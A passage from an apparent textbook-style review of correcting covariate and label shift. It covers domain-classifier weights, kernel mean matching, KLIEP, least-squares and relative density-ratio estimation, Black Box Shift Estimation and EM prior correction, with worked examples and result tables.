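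Removing one class, by contrast, is correctable because every remaining deployment image still resembles training images. If zeros make up a tenth of the training images and none of the deployment images, the correct weights are 0 for zeros and 1.11 for the other digits, and the effective sample size is 90% of the training set. Yet this shift was among the hardest to detect. The tests on the label classifier's outputs detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000, compared with 63% and 100% for strong noise. The same pattern appeared when the bell curves moved sideways.

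### Using confident examples to judge harm

A detected shift may be harmless. To check, Rabanser and colleagues took the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to deployment, obtained correct labels for them, and measured the original model's accuracy on them. If accuracy was low, they called the shift harmful. By the odds identity, the selected images have the largest estimated w and are the ones the training data covers least.

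The researchers tried this on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. Training used views from 0° to 175°, and deployment used views from 180° to 355°. The tests detected the difference, and correctly found none when the researchers mixed the angles at random. But the label classifier did just as well on the new views, so it needed no correction. Weighting would have worked poorly anyway, because the training set contained no views from the other side.

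The method also detected an unplanned shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which were supposed to be a random split. Many of the examples the classifier was most confident about were sixes. On average, the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which corrects for testing every pixel. The harm check also classed this shift as harmless.

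The researchers report that the check separated harmful from harmless shifts across their experiments and needed labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sample. They acknowledge that access to correct labels is a strong assumption. The check uses only the most unusual images, so it could raise an alarm over a rare group that barely affects the overall error, or miss a model that fails on more ordinary deployment images.

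### Training with the classifier's odds

Bickel and colleagues proposed a two-stage method for correcting the shift. It first trains a logistic regression to separate training inputs from deployment inputs, then uses the resulting odds as weights for training the model that predicts the labels. They also proposed an integrated method that fits both models together, because fixing the weights first may not give the best combination. With exponential loss, the joint problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

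Their main experiment was on spam. They trained filters on 1,000 emails from various sources and adapted them to nine people's inboxes, using between 32 and 2,048 unlabelled emails from each. The unweighted filter already ranked spam against legitimate mail with an AUC of 0.994, which leaves an error of 0.006. With about a thousand unlabelled emails, the integrated method with exponential loss reduced that error by an average of 30%. The two-stage method did nearly as well. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them did no better than the unweighted filter.

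A second experiment classified papers as machine learning or networking. The training papers dated from before 1996 and the deployment papers from after 1996, with each paper represented by the frequencies of about 40,000 words. The baseline AUC was 0.998, and the integrated methods cut the remaining error by 15%. A third experiment used radar data from 29 minefields, training on one field and testing on another. The baseline AUC was only 0.64, and weighting raised it by at most a few thousandths.

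With 40,000 features and a couple of thousand papers, an unrestricted logistic regression could separate the two periods perfectly and produce useless weights. A penalty on large coefficients prevents this by pulling all the weights towards a common value. The penalty's strength therefore determines how much correction is made. Bickel and colleagues chose it using information that a developer may not have. For spam, they tuned it on labelled emails from one further inbox. They also describe tuning the two-stage method without such labels, by choosing the penalty with which the classifier best predicts the origin of held-out inputs.

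### Weights from learned features

On raw images, a domain classifier can exploit any difference in lighting or background, even one unrelated to the label. In *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore trained the domain classifier on features from inside a deep network instead of on pixels, and used the resulting weights to choose between models. Networks for this kind of problem often learn features that look similar in the training and deployment data, which improves overlap and makes the weights less variable. But the features may also drop information that matters for the label. The distribution of labels given the features can then differ between training and deployment even if the distribution given the full image does not.

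*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares label predictors trained on learned features with no weights, with domain-classifier weights from the raw inputs, and with domain-classifier weights from the learned features. The six datasets are two synthetic ones (Circle and Moon), three small tables of records, and Office-Caltech, which consists of photographs of objects from four sources. The figures are accuracies in deployment, averaged over ten runs.

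| Dataset | No weights | Weights from raw inputs | Weights from learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 95.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Moon | 84.8% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| Blood | 63.0% | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| Breast cancer | 90.6% | 90.6% | 92.2% |
| Haberman | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Office-Caltech | 66.7% | 67.2% | 68.9% |

Weights from raw inputs helped on three datasets, made no difference on two and lowered accuracy by three points on Moon. Weights from learned features did best on every dataset, though several gains were small and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. The researchers also raised the weights to a power of at most 1 to make them less extreme, so the table doesn't show how well the full density ratio would have worked.

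The gain is least certain on photographs. When the networks started from parameters pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the method did worse than every competitor, including ordinary training with no adaptation, on three of the four Office-Caltech sources. The competitors differ in more than their weights, so the comparison can't isolate what the weights contributed. Jiao and colleagues also point out that Office-Caltech may not satisfy the covariate shift assumption.

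Even with labelled examples from both populations, it would be hard to tell whether the distribution of labels given inputs has changed. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved that when inputs are continuous, a test for such a change that keeps false alarms to 5% in every case cannot detect any particular change more than 5% of the time. Useful tests therefore need further assumptions, such as that the distributions are smooth. This limit does not apply to detecting a change in the inputs themselves.

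## Case: fitting the ratio directly, from KLIEP to relative ratios

A developer can fit a function ŵ(x) directly to the density ratio instead of converting a domain classifier's odds into weights. Researchers developed several methods for this between 2006 and 2011. Masashi Sugiyama, Takafumi Kanamori, Makoto Yamada and their colleagues in Japan did much of this work, and they used the same kind of estimator to test for a shift and to weight training examples.

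Ordinary curve fitting needs target values, but nobody can observe w(x) at any input. The methods therefore use the identity w(x)p(x) = q(x) to turn a training average containing w into a deployment average without w, which can be estimated from a sample of deployment inputs.

### Kernel mean matching

With the right weights, the weighted training average of any function equals its plain average in deployment. Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, built an estimator on this fact. Their method, kernel mean matching, looks for weights β₁, β₂, … on the training examples that make the two averages agree for many functions at once. Matching the mean of x alone would not be enough, because many different sets of weights give the same mean. The method therefore uses a kernel, a measure of similarity such as

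K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²))

This Gaussian kernel covers so many functions that, in the population, only the true ratio matches all of their averages. With n_p training inputs xᵢ and n_q deployment inputs x′ⱼ, the method minimizes

½ Σᵢ Σₖ βᵢβₖ K(xᵢ, xₖ) − Σᵢ κᵢβᵢ, where κᵢ = (n_p/n_q) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and an average weight within ε of 1. A training input with many deployment inputs nearby has a large κᵢ, which raises its weight. The double sum lowers the weights of training inputs that have many training neighbours. This is a quadratic program, for which standard software finds the global minimum.

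The limit B is a form of clipping. Huang and colleagues set B to 1,000 and ε to (√n_p − 1)/√n_p. With 100 training examples, ε is 0.9, so the average weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9. The average doesn't matter much for choosing a model, but a developer who wants to estimate the deployment loss should rescale the weights to average 1.

In all 23 experiments on deliberately biased samples, the method beat training without weights, and in 13 it also beat weights computed from the true sampling probabilities. Estimated weights can do better than exact ones because they also even out chance imbalances in the sample. Huang and colleagues also proved that even with exact weights, the two averages may differ by an amount of the order of √(B²/n_p + 1/n_q), where B is the largest ratio and n_p and n_q are the numbers of training and deployment examples. If B is 10, then 10,000 training examples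 match the averages about as closely as 100 deployment examples would.

The main weakness is the need to choose the kernel width σ. Changing σ changes the set of functions to match, so a smaller mismatch at one width doesn't mean better weights. In their review of these methods, Sugiyama and colleagues found no strong justification for the usual default, the median distance between inputs. A developer also can't simply pick the width that gives the final model the lowest error, because under covariate shift that error must be weighted using the very weights the developer is trying to choose.

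### KLIEP

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, proposed a method that allows cross-validation: the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP. If ŵ is close to the true ratio, then ŵ(x)p(x) should be close to q(x). KLIEP measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

∫ q(x) log[q(x)/(ŵ(x)p(x))] dx = ∫ q(x) log w(x) dx − ∫ q(x) log ŵ(x) dx

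Only the last term depends on ŵ, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the average of log ŵ in deployment. This needs a constraint, because doubling ŵ everywhere would always raise that average by log 2. The true ratio averages 1 in training, so KLIEP requires the same of ŵ. With samples in place of populations, KLIEP solves

maximize (1/n_q) Σⱼ log ŵ(x′ⱼ) subject to (1/n_p) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1 and ŵ ≥ 0

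In the hospital example with one weight per age group, the solution is each group's deployment share divided by its training share, which gives 0.4, 1 and 2.5, as before.

For continuous inputs, KLIEP models the ratio as a weighted sum of basis functions, ŵ(x) = Σ αₗφₗ(x), with no negative coefficients. The basis functions are Gaussian kernels centred on up to 100 randomly chosen deployment inputs. The centres are deployment inputs because the ratio tends to be large where deployment inputs are common and training inputs are rare, and the model should be most detailed there. The algorithm moves the coefficients in the direction that raises the objective, adjusts them to meet the constraint, sets any negative ones to zero, and rescales them, repeating these steps until the coefficients settle. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

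Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation*, replaced the sum with an exponential, setting ŵ(x) to exp(Σ αₗψₗ(x)) divided by its training average. This ŵ is never negative and always averages 1 over the training data, so no constraints remain. The deployment data enter only through the average of each feature ψₗ, which takes one pass to compute, even over millions of inputs. Without a penalty on the coefficients, the solution makes each feature's weighted training average equal its deployment average, which is the matching idea again with a finite list of features. For the two bell curves, the single feature x is enough, because the true ratio is exp(μx − μ²/2).

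### Least squares

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, fitted the ratio by least squares. The quantity to minimize is

½ ∫ (ŵ(x) − w(x))² p(x) dx = ½ ∫ ŵ(x)² p(x) dx − ∫ ŵ(x)w(x)p(x) dx + ½ ∫ w(x)² p(x) dx

The last term doesn't depend on ŵ and can be dropped. In the middle term w(x)p(x) is q(x), so the unknown ratio disappears and leaves

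J(ŵ) = ½ × (training average of ŵ²) − (deployment average of ŵ)

Two samples of inputs, one from training and one from deployment, are enough to estimate J. If the ratio is modeled as a sum of basis functions with weights α, J becomes ½αᵀHα − hᵀα. Each entry of the matrix H is the training average of a product of two basis functions, and each entry of the vector h is the deployment average of one basis function.

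The original version, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), requires non-negative coefficients and therefore a quadratic program. Unconstrained LSIF, or uLSIF, drops the requirement and adds a penalty ½λαᵀα. Setting the derivative to zero gives a system of linear equations:

(H + λI)α = h

A computer solves this in one step, and uLSIF then sets any negative coefficients to zero.

A small example can be solved by hand. Let the training inputs be −1, 0 and 1 and the deployment inputs 0, 1 and 1. Take the model ŵ(x) = a + bx, which has the basis functions 1 and x, with no penalty. In training, x averages 0 and x² averages 2/3; in deployment, x averages 2/3. The equations are

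1·a + 0·b = 1

0·a + (2/3)·b = 2/3

so a = b = 1 and ŵ(x) = 1 + x. The training inputs get weights 0, 1 and 2. Counting confirms this: the value −1 never occurs in deployment, 0 makes up a third of both samples, and 1 is twice as common in deployment.

The example also shows two weaknesses. At x = −2 the fitted ratio would be −1, but a density ratio can't be negative. uLSIF avoids this with Gaussian kernels, which are never negative. A penalty also pulls the coefficients towards zero, which can move the average weight away from 1. With λ = 1/3 the solution is a = 0.75 and b = 0.67, and the three weights average 0.75.

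Kanamori and colleagues compared the methods on the nine benchmark datasets the KLIEP researchers had used, with 100 training and 500 deployment inputs. The table gives averages over the datasets, with 100 trials per dataset.

| Weights | Test error relative to no weights | Computing time relative to uLSIF |
|---|---|---|
| Two estimated densities, divided | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.17 | 3.50 |
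| Logistic regression | 1.07 | 3.27 |
| KLIEP | 0.95 | 3.64 |
| uLSIF | 0.96 | 1.00 |

KLIEP and uLSIF were about equally accurate, but uLSIF was much faster. Both again improved modestly on using no weights. Kernel mean matching did worse than no weights here, but its result depends heavily on the kernel width. In the KLIEP paper's tests, its relative error was 0.98 at one width and 1.20 at another.

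### Cross-validating a ratio

With KLIEP and uLSIF, a developer can choose the kernel width by estimating the method's objective on held-out data. For KLIEP, the developer holds out some deployment inputs, fits ŵ to the rest for each candidate width, and picks the width with the highest average log ŵ on the held-out inputs. The constraint can still use all the training inputs, which helps when they are scarce.

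For uLSIF, the developer holds out inputs from both samples and chooses the width and penalty with the lowest J on them. In the population, the difference in J between two candidate models equals the difference in their squared error, so comparing them doesn't require knowing w. A useful reference point, not given in the papers, is the model ŵ = 1, which assumes no shift and always scores ½ − 1 = −½. If the best candidate scores above −½ on held-out data, its weights are probably worse than using no weights.

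Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time, normally requires a new fit for every example. With uLSIF, a matrix identity gives all the scores from a single inversion. When Kanamori and colleagues searched a 9 × 9 grid of widths and penalties, uLSIF took a fifth to a tenth as long as logistic regression.

A low squared error also limits how much wrong weights can bias the estimated loss. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, show that using ŵ instead of w changes the estimated loss by the training average of the product of (ŵ − w) and the loss. This bias is at most the root-mean-square error of ŵ times the root-mean-square loss.

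### One formula for all the methods

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, brought these methods and logistic regression into one framework. Take any strictly convex function f and draw its tangent at ŵ. The Bregman divergence is the height of the curve above this tangent at w:

f(w) − f(ŵ) − f′(ŵ)(w − ŵ)

It is zero only when ŵ = w. Averaging it over the training population and replacing w(x)p(x) with q(x), as in the least-squares derivation, gives an objective without the unknown ratio:

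training average of [f′(ŵ)ŵ − f(ŵ)] − deployment average of f′(ŵ)

Different choices of f give different methods.

| f(t) | Objective to minimize | Method |
|---|---|---|
| ½t² | ½ training average of ŵ² − deployment average of ŵ | LSIF, uLSIF |
| t log t − t | training average of ŵ − deployment average of log ŵ | KLIEP |
| t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | training average of log(1 + ŵ) + deployment average of log(1 + 1/ŵ) | Logistic regression |

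KLIEP's constraint follows from its row of the table, because the best scale for ŵ is the one that makes it average 1 on the training data. For logistic regression, substituting the classifier's odds c/(1 − c) for ŵ gives the ordinary logistic loss when the two samples are the same size. *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) reviews a more general result of Menon and Ong, which links losses for probability classifiers to Bregman divergences between ratios, and extends it to samples of unequal size. Kernel mean matching also fits this framework, since it minimizes the size of the gradient of the least-squares objective that LSIF minimizes directly.

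The choice of f determines how heavily errors in large weights are penalized. For a small error, the divergence is about ½f″(w)(ŵ − w)². If the true weight w is 100 and the estimate ŵ is off by 1, the penalty is 1/2 under least squares, 1/200 under KLIEP and about 1/20,000 under logistic regression. Least squares therefore puts the most emphasis on getting large weights right, but a few deployment inputs from a region with little training data can dominate the fit.

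Researchers have since applied the framework to generative models (*One-step Diffusion Models with Bregman Density Ratio Matching*, 2025) and to the safety training of language models (*BSO*, 2026).

### A two-sample test from the same fit

The least-squares fit also gives an estimate of the Pearson divergence. Because w averages 1 in training and w(x)²p(x) = w(x)q(x),

½ ∫ (w(x) − 1)² p(x) dx = ½ × (deployment average of w) − ½

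In the three-point example, the fitted ratio is 1, 2 and 2 at the deployment inputs, so the estimate is ½ × 5/3 − ½ = 1/3. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) used this estimate as the statistic for a permutation test in *Least-squares two-sample test*. Each shuffle requires a new fit, but uLSIF is fast enough to make hundreds of fits practical.

There are 20 ways to divide the example's six inputs into a training group and a deployment group of three each. In 14 of them the estimate is at least 1/3, so the p-value is 14/20 = 0.7 and the data give no evidence of a shift. (One of the 14 has 1, 1 and 1 as its training group. Its equations have no solution unless a penalty is added, and with a tiny penalty the estimate is enormous.) With so few inputs, the weights 0, 1 and 2 may reflect only chance, even though they looked like a strong correction.

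A single fit can therefore provide the weights, the test statistic and the effective sample size. The effective sample size, as a share of the actual sample size, is 1/(1 + 2 × Pearson divergence), which is 60% here by the formula for bell curves. Calculating it directly from the three weights gives the same figure.

The divergence changes if p and q swap places, and a test may work better in one direction than the other. The ratio q/p is hard to estimate where training inputs are rare, and p/q is hard to estimate where deployment inputs are rare. Sugiyama and colleagues suggested running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value. This misses fewer real shifts but could, at worst, double the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

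### The relative density ratio

When w has no upper limit, estimating it is hard in either role. Yamada and colleagues proved that the error of the uLSIF divergence estimate depends on the largest value of the ratio, which is infinite even for two bell curves moved apart. They proposed estimating the relative density ratio instead:

w_α(x) = q(x)/(αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)) = w(x)/(αw(x) + 1 − α), with 0 ≤ α < 1

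The denominator of the relative ratio w_α is the density of a mixed population, with a fraction α from deployment and the rest from training. This denominator is at least αq(x), even where p(x) is zero, so w_α never exceeds 1/α. At α = 0, w_α is the ordinary ratio. The fitting method, RuLSIF, is the same as uLSIF except that H averages over the mixed population. Its Pearson divergence compares q with that mixture.

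At α = ½ the relative ratio is 2q/(p + q), which is twice the probability that a domain classifier should output when trained on equally many samples from each distribution. Weighting by the classifier's probability instead of its odds is therefore a form of relative weighting.

However, w_α is the wrong weight for converting training averages into deployment averages. In the hospital example at α = ½, the weights 0.4, 1 and 2.5 become 0.57, 1 and 1.43. After these weights are rescaled to average 1, the weighted error is 14.9%, only about halfway from the unweighted error of 11.5% to the true deployment error of 19%. But the effective share of the sample rises from 61% to 87%.

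For bell curves two units apart, α = ½ raises the effective size of 10,000 training examples from 183 to about 4,500. But the weighted data are now centred at 1, so the developer has a fairly precise estimate for a population midway between training at 0 and deployment at 2. Converting w_α back into w would restore the original difficulty, because at α = ½ relative ratios of 1.98 and 1.99 correspond to weights of 99 and 199.

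Smoothing can also make a test miss a shift. As α approaches 1, w_α approaches 1 everywhere, which is the value it takes when there is no shift. In simulations with normal distributions, Yamada and colleagues found that α = 0.95 sometimes flattened the ratio too much for the test to work, while intermediate values worked reasonably well in all the simulations.

### Relative ratios in testing

Yamada and colleagues then applied RuLSIF to real data for two-sample testing, outlier detection and weighting. For testing, they used ten small classification datasets, with 19 to 100 examples per sample. They measured false alarms by splitting the examples of one class into two samples, and created a shift by replacing half of one sample with examples of the other class. They ran the test in both directions, kept the smaller p-value, and compared the results with those of a test based on the maximum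 mean discrepancy. The table shows results averaged over the ten datasets.

| Test at the 5% level | False alarms | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 5% | 48% |
| RuLSIF, α = 0 | 10% | 54% |
| RuLSIF, α = 0.5 | 7% | 58% |
| RuLSIF, α = 0.95 | 11% | 48% |

The middle value of α did best among the RuLSIF tests on both counts. Its lead over the older maximum mean discrepancy test is less convincing, because most of it comes from one two-dimensional dataset, on which RuLSIF detected 98% of shifts and the older test detected 20%. On the other nine datasets, the average detection rates were 53% for RuLSIF and 51% for the older test, and RuLSIF also raised more false alarms.

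### Relative ratios in outlier detection

For outlier detection, one sample contains only regular examples and the other also contains a few outliers. The researchers put the regular sample in the numerator, so outliers should get ratios near zero. They compared RuLSIF with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around regular data. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that a random outlier gets a lower ratio than a random regular example. The averages below are over 100 trials on each dataset.

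| Datasets | One-class support vector machine | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with 2 to 21 input dimensions | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Thirteen with 50 to 256 input dimensions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

On the speech, text and digit data in the second row, α = 0.95 did best on 12 of the 13 datasets. The exact relative ratio ranks inputs identically for every α, because w_α increases with w, so the gain must come from easier estimation. In a simulation with 5% outliers, α = 0 was best in one dimension (0.933 against 0.896 for α = 0.95) but worst in ten dimensions (0.842 against 0.859).

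### Relative ratios in weighting

The weighting task was to recognize activities from an iPod touch's motion sensor. The training data came from 20 users who had labelled their activities, and the deployment data from a new user who had not. In each of 100 runs, the researchers drew 500 labelled training examples and 200 unlabelled deployment examples, then measured accuracy on 800 further examples from the new user. Besides the full ratio, they tried its square root, an older way of making weights less extreme.

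| Task | No weights | Relative ratio, α = 0.5 | Square root of the ratio | Full ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | 80.3% | 88.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Walking or cycling | 88.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| Walking or taking a train | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.3% |

The full ratio lowered accuracy on two of the tasks, while the relative ratio raised it on all three. Taking the square root requires an estimate of w first, so errors in that estimate carry over, whereas RuLSIF estimates its milder weights directly. The comparison covers only three tasks and one value of α. A new user may also move differently during the same activity, which would break the covariate shift assumption.

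Yamada and colleagues tested for shifts on some datasets and corrected them on others, so these results don't show that one fit would work well for both. A developer might well want a different α for each, because a larger α makes the ratio easier to estimate but leaves more of the shift uncorrected.

### Theory and neural networks in 2025 and 2026

According to Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, most work on least-squares fitting and related methods studies the error averaged over all inputs. A recent example is the analysis of feedforward neural networks by Xu, Yu and Huang (2025). Holzmann and Meister instead study the error at a single input x. Their estimator fits a polynomial to the ratio in a small window around x, using the least-squares objective with more weight on inputs closer to x, and takes the polynomial's value at x as the estimate.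 If the polynomial is a constant, the estimate is the ratio of two kernel density estimates with the same window.

Let β be the smoothness of the ratio (roughly, how many derivatives it has), d the number of input dimensions and n the size of the smaller sample. The expected squared error then shrinks like

n^(−2β/(2β + d))

and no method can achieve a better rate over the same class of problems. At β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 64 times as much in 20 dimensions. Holzmann and Meister assume that the ratio is smooth but not that p and q are. They also prove that their assumptions are too weak for any method to estimate p and q reliably across the whole class. In this setting, therefore, estimating the ratio really is easier than estimating the two densities. They also show that the estimate's error is approximately normal in large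 samples, which allows confidence intervals for individual weights, even at the edge of the training region.

These guarantees require enough training data near x and a bounded ratio there. Unbounded ratios need separate theory, such as that of Liu and colleagues.

Neural networks can replace the basis functions, but a very flexible network can drive the estimated least-squares objective J towards minus infinity by outputting zero at every training input and an enormous value at every deployment input. The resulting weights are useless. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) adds a correction that stops part of the estimated objective from falling below zero.

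Enabe and Provasi instead train a small network on the least-squares objective and constrain the weights it outputs to average 1 over the training data. For one-dimensional inputs, they also require the weighted averages of x and x² to match those in deployment, which is the idea behind kernel mean matching. They tested the method on pairs of bell curves 0.5, 1.5 and 2 units apart, with 10,000 inputs from each population. For the widest gap, they also tried clipping the weights at 60. The exact ratio exceeds 60 for inputs above about 3.05, which make up about 15% of the deployment population.

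On two real datasets, the network's weights gave a lower deployment error than training without weights or with older direct estimators. Enabe and Provasi set pass criteria before running the experiments, and the method met all but one: its upper bound on the deployment error held less often than it should have. The bound failed more often in data splits with larger label shift, that is, a larger change in the share of each class. Weights based on the inputs alone could not make the bound reliable under such shift.

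## Case: a change in how common each class is

Under label shift, the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same, so the ratio of the joint densities depends on the label alone:

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = q(y)p(x|y)/(p(y)p(x|y)) = q(y)/p(y) = w(y)

For small colour photographs in ten classes, a developer needs ten weights, one per class, instead of a function of 3,072 pixel values. Overlap is also less of a problem, because the training data only have to include every class that occurs in deployment. The weight for class y cannot exceed 1/p(y). If the ten classes are equally common in training, the largest possible weight is 10, and the effective sample size is at least a tenth of the actual one, however large the shift is.

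Deployment data come without labels, so the developer can't count the classes. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), Lipton, Wang and Smola calculated the weights from an ordinary classifier's predictions. They named the method Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) because it uses only the classifier's outputs, which can be inaccurate, biased or uncalibrated. They later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

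### From prediction rates to weights

Let f(x) be the class that the classifier predicts. Inputs from a given class look the same in both populations, so the classifier confuses that class with others at the same rates in both. The share of deployment inputs for which it predicts class i is therefore

q(f(x) = i) = Σⱼ p(f(x) = i | y = j) q(y = j) = Σⱼ p(f(x) = i, y = j) w(j)

The last step replaces q(y = j) with w(j)p(y = j). The joint probabilities p(f(x) = i, y = j) form the confusion matrix C, which the developer can estimate from held-out training examples. If r lists how often the classifier predicts each class in deployment, then r = Cw, and inverting C gives w = C⁻¹r.

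Suppose a classifier looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It correctly flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). In training, 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the confusion matrix is

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| Predicted negative | 0.01 | 0.855 | 0.865 |

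In deployment, the share of positive predictions rises from 13.5% to 30%. The two equations are

0.09·w₁ + 0.045·w₀ = 0.30

0.01·w₁ + 0.855·w₀ = 0.70

The solution is w₁ ≈ 2.94 for patients with pneumonia and w₀ ≈ 0.78 for the others, so the prevalence in deployment is about 29.4%. With two classes, one can also compute the prevalence directly as (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05). Weighting reduces the effective sample size only to 70% of the actual one.

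### The test on predicted labels

If C is invertible, the prediction rates can stay the same only if every weight is 1. Under label shift, a developer can therefore test for a change in class frequencies by comparing the classifier's predictions on held-out training inputs with its predictions on deployment inputs. Any two-sample test works, and it only has to compare one column of predictions.

In the pneumonia example, 100 deployment patients are more than enough to detect the shift. The share of positives among them is 16.5 percentage points higher than before, and its standard error would be 3.4 points if nothing had changed. But 100 patients allow only a rough correction, because a 95% interval for w₁ runs from about 1.9 to 4.0 even if the confusion matrix is known exactly.

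Lipton and colleagues tried the test on MNIST by removing some fives from the training data. With no shift, false alarms occurred at the intended rate. With half the fives missing, the test detected the shift more often than a kernel test on the raw images, and almost as often as a test that used the true deployment labels. Training the classifier for longer made the test more powerful. Label-classifier outputs also did better than a domain classifier in the image comparison by Rabanser and colleagues.

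### How accurate the weights are

Lipton and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (constant/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n_p/n_p + k log n_q/n_q)

The left side is the sum of squared errors in the weights. There are n_p held-out training examples, n_q deployment inputs and k classes. The smallest singular value of C, σ, measures how far C is from being non-invertible. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class in training. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes at all, σ is 0 and the method fails.

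For the pneumonia classifier, σ is 0.089, close to the 0.1 that a perfect classifier would have. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.45 has σ = 0.014, and the bound requires about 40 times as many examples for an equally accurate estimate. The reason can be seen in the shortcut, which divides by the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate. An error of one percentage point in the share of positive predictions therefore becomes an error in prevalence of 1.2 points with the good classifier and 10 points with the poor one.

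The bound also requires n_p to exceed 80 log(n_p)/σ², which for the pneumonia classifier is about 117,000 labelled examples. With fewer, the estimated matrix can by chance come close to having no inverse, and the weights can then be arbitrarily wrong. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, removed this requirement by estimating the departures from no shift, θ = w − 1, with a penalty on their size:

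minimize ‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

Here b is the change in the prediction rates and Δ is an upper limit on the error in the estimated C. The method then uses the weights 1 + λθ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is set to a small value when data are scarce. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with few deployment examples, partial weights gave at least 10% higher accuracy than either full weights or no weights.

A developer may also want to know how uncertain each weight is. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, put a confidence interval around every entry of C and r, and keep all non-negative weights w that satisfy

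C_upper·w ≥ r_lower and C_lower·w ≤ r_upper

Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. These ranges contain the true weights with a guaranteed probability at any sample size, provided that label shift holds. Li and colleagues used them to build sets of labels meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time. On a dataset of news articles with images, sets built from BBSE's single estimate contained the correct label less than 90% of the time under the most extreme shifts, while sets built from the ranges stayed above 90% but were larger.

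### The full procedure

Lipton and colleagues combine these steps into an algorithm for retraining the classifier:

1. Split the labelled training data in half and train a classifier on one half.
2. Estimate the confusion matrix on the other half. If its smallest singular value is below a chosen threshold, set every weight to 1.
3. Otherwise, compute the prediction rates in deployment and solve for w.
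4. Set any negative weights to 0.
5. Train a new classifier on the first half, multiplying each example's loss by the weight for its label.

Negative weights can arise when a class is rare in deployment. If only 4% of the X-rays tested positive, fewer than the 5% expected from false positives alone, the estimated prevalence would be −1.2% and w₁ would be −0.12. Training with a negative weight would reward the classifier for getting pneumonia cases wrong.

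If a classifier never predicts some rare class, its confusion matrix has no inverse. The developer can then average the classifier's output probabilities instead of counting its predicted classes, or merge the rare class with another.

Lipton and colleagues also warn that the correction might damage the classifier when nothing has shifted, because the estimated weights are never exactly 1. If shifts are only occasional, they recommend testing the predictions for a shift first and correcting only if the test detects one. The test requires no extra data because it uses the same prediction rates as the correction.

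### Correcting the probabilities without retraining

If the classifier outputs probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability of class i directly:

q(i|x) = w(i)p(i|x) / Σⱼ w(j)p(j|x)

With the weights above, an X-ray that had a 40% probability of pneumonia in training has a 71% probability in deployment. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, also uses this formula to estimate the weights. The procedure, a form of expectation maximization (EM), starts from the training shares of the classes. It uses them to correct the probabilities for every deployment input, then averages the corrected probabilities to get new estimates of the class shares. It repeats both steps until the shares stop changing.

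In the pneumonia example, a patient in the training data has a 67% probability of pneumonia if the prediction is positive and 1.2% if it is negative. Averaging these probabilities over the deployment patients, 30% of whom test positive, gives a prevalence of 20.8%. Correcting the two probabilities for this prevalence and averaging again gives 26.6%. Repeating the process gives 28.6%, and the estimates eventually converge to 29.4%, the same answer as BBSE. At that prevalence, a patient with a positive prediction has an 88% probability of pneumonia.

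Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. EM can learn more from an input's detailed class probabilities than BBSE learns from its predicted class. But the probabilities must be calibrated, and those of neural networks often are not.

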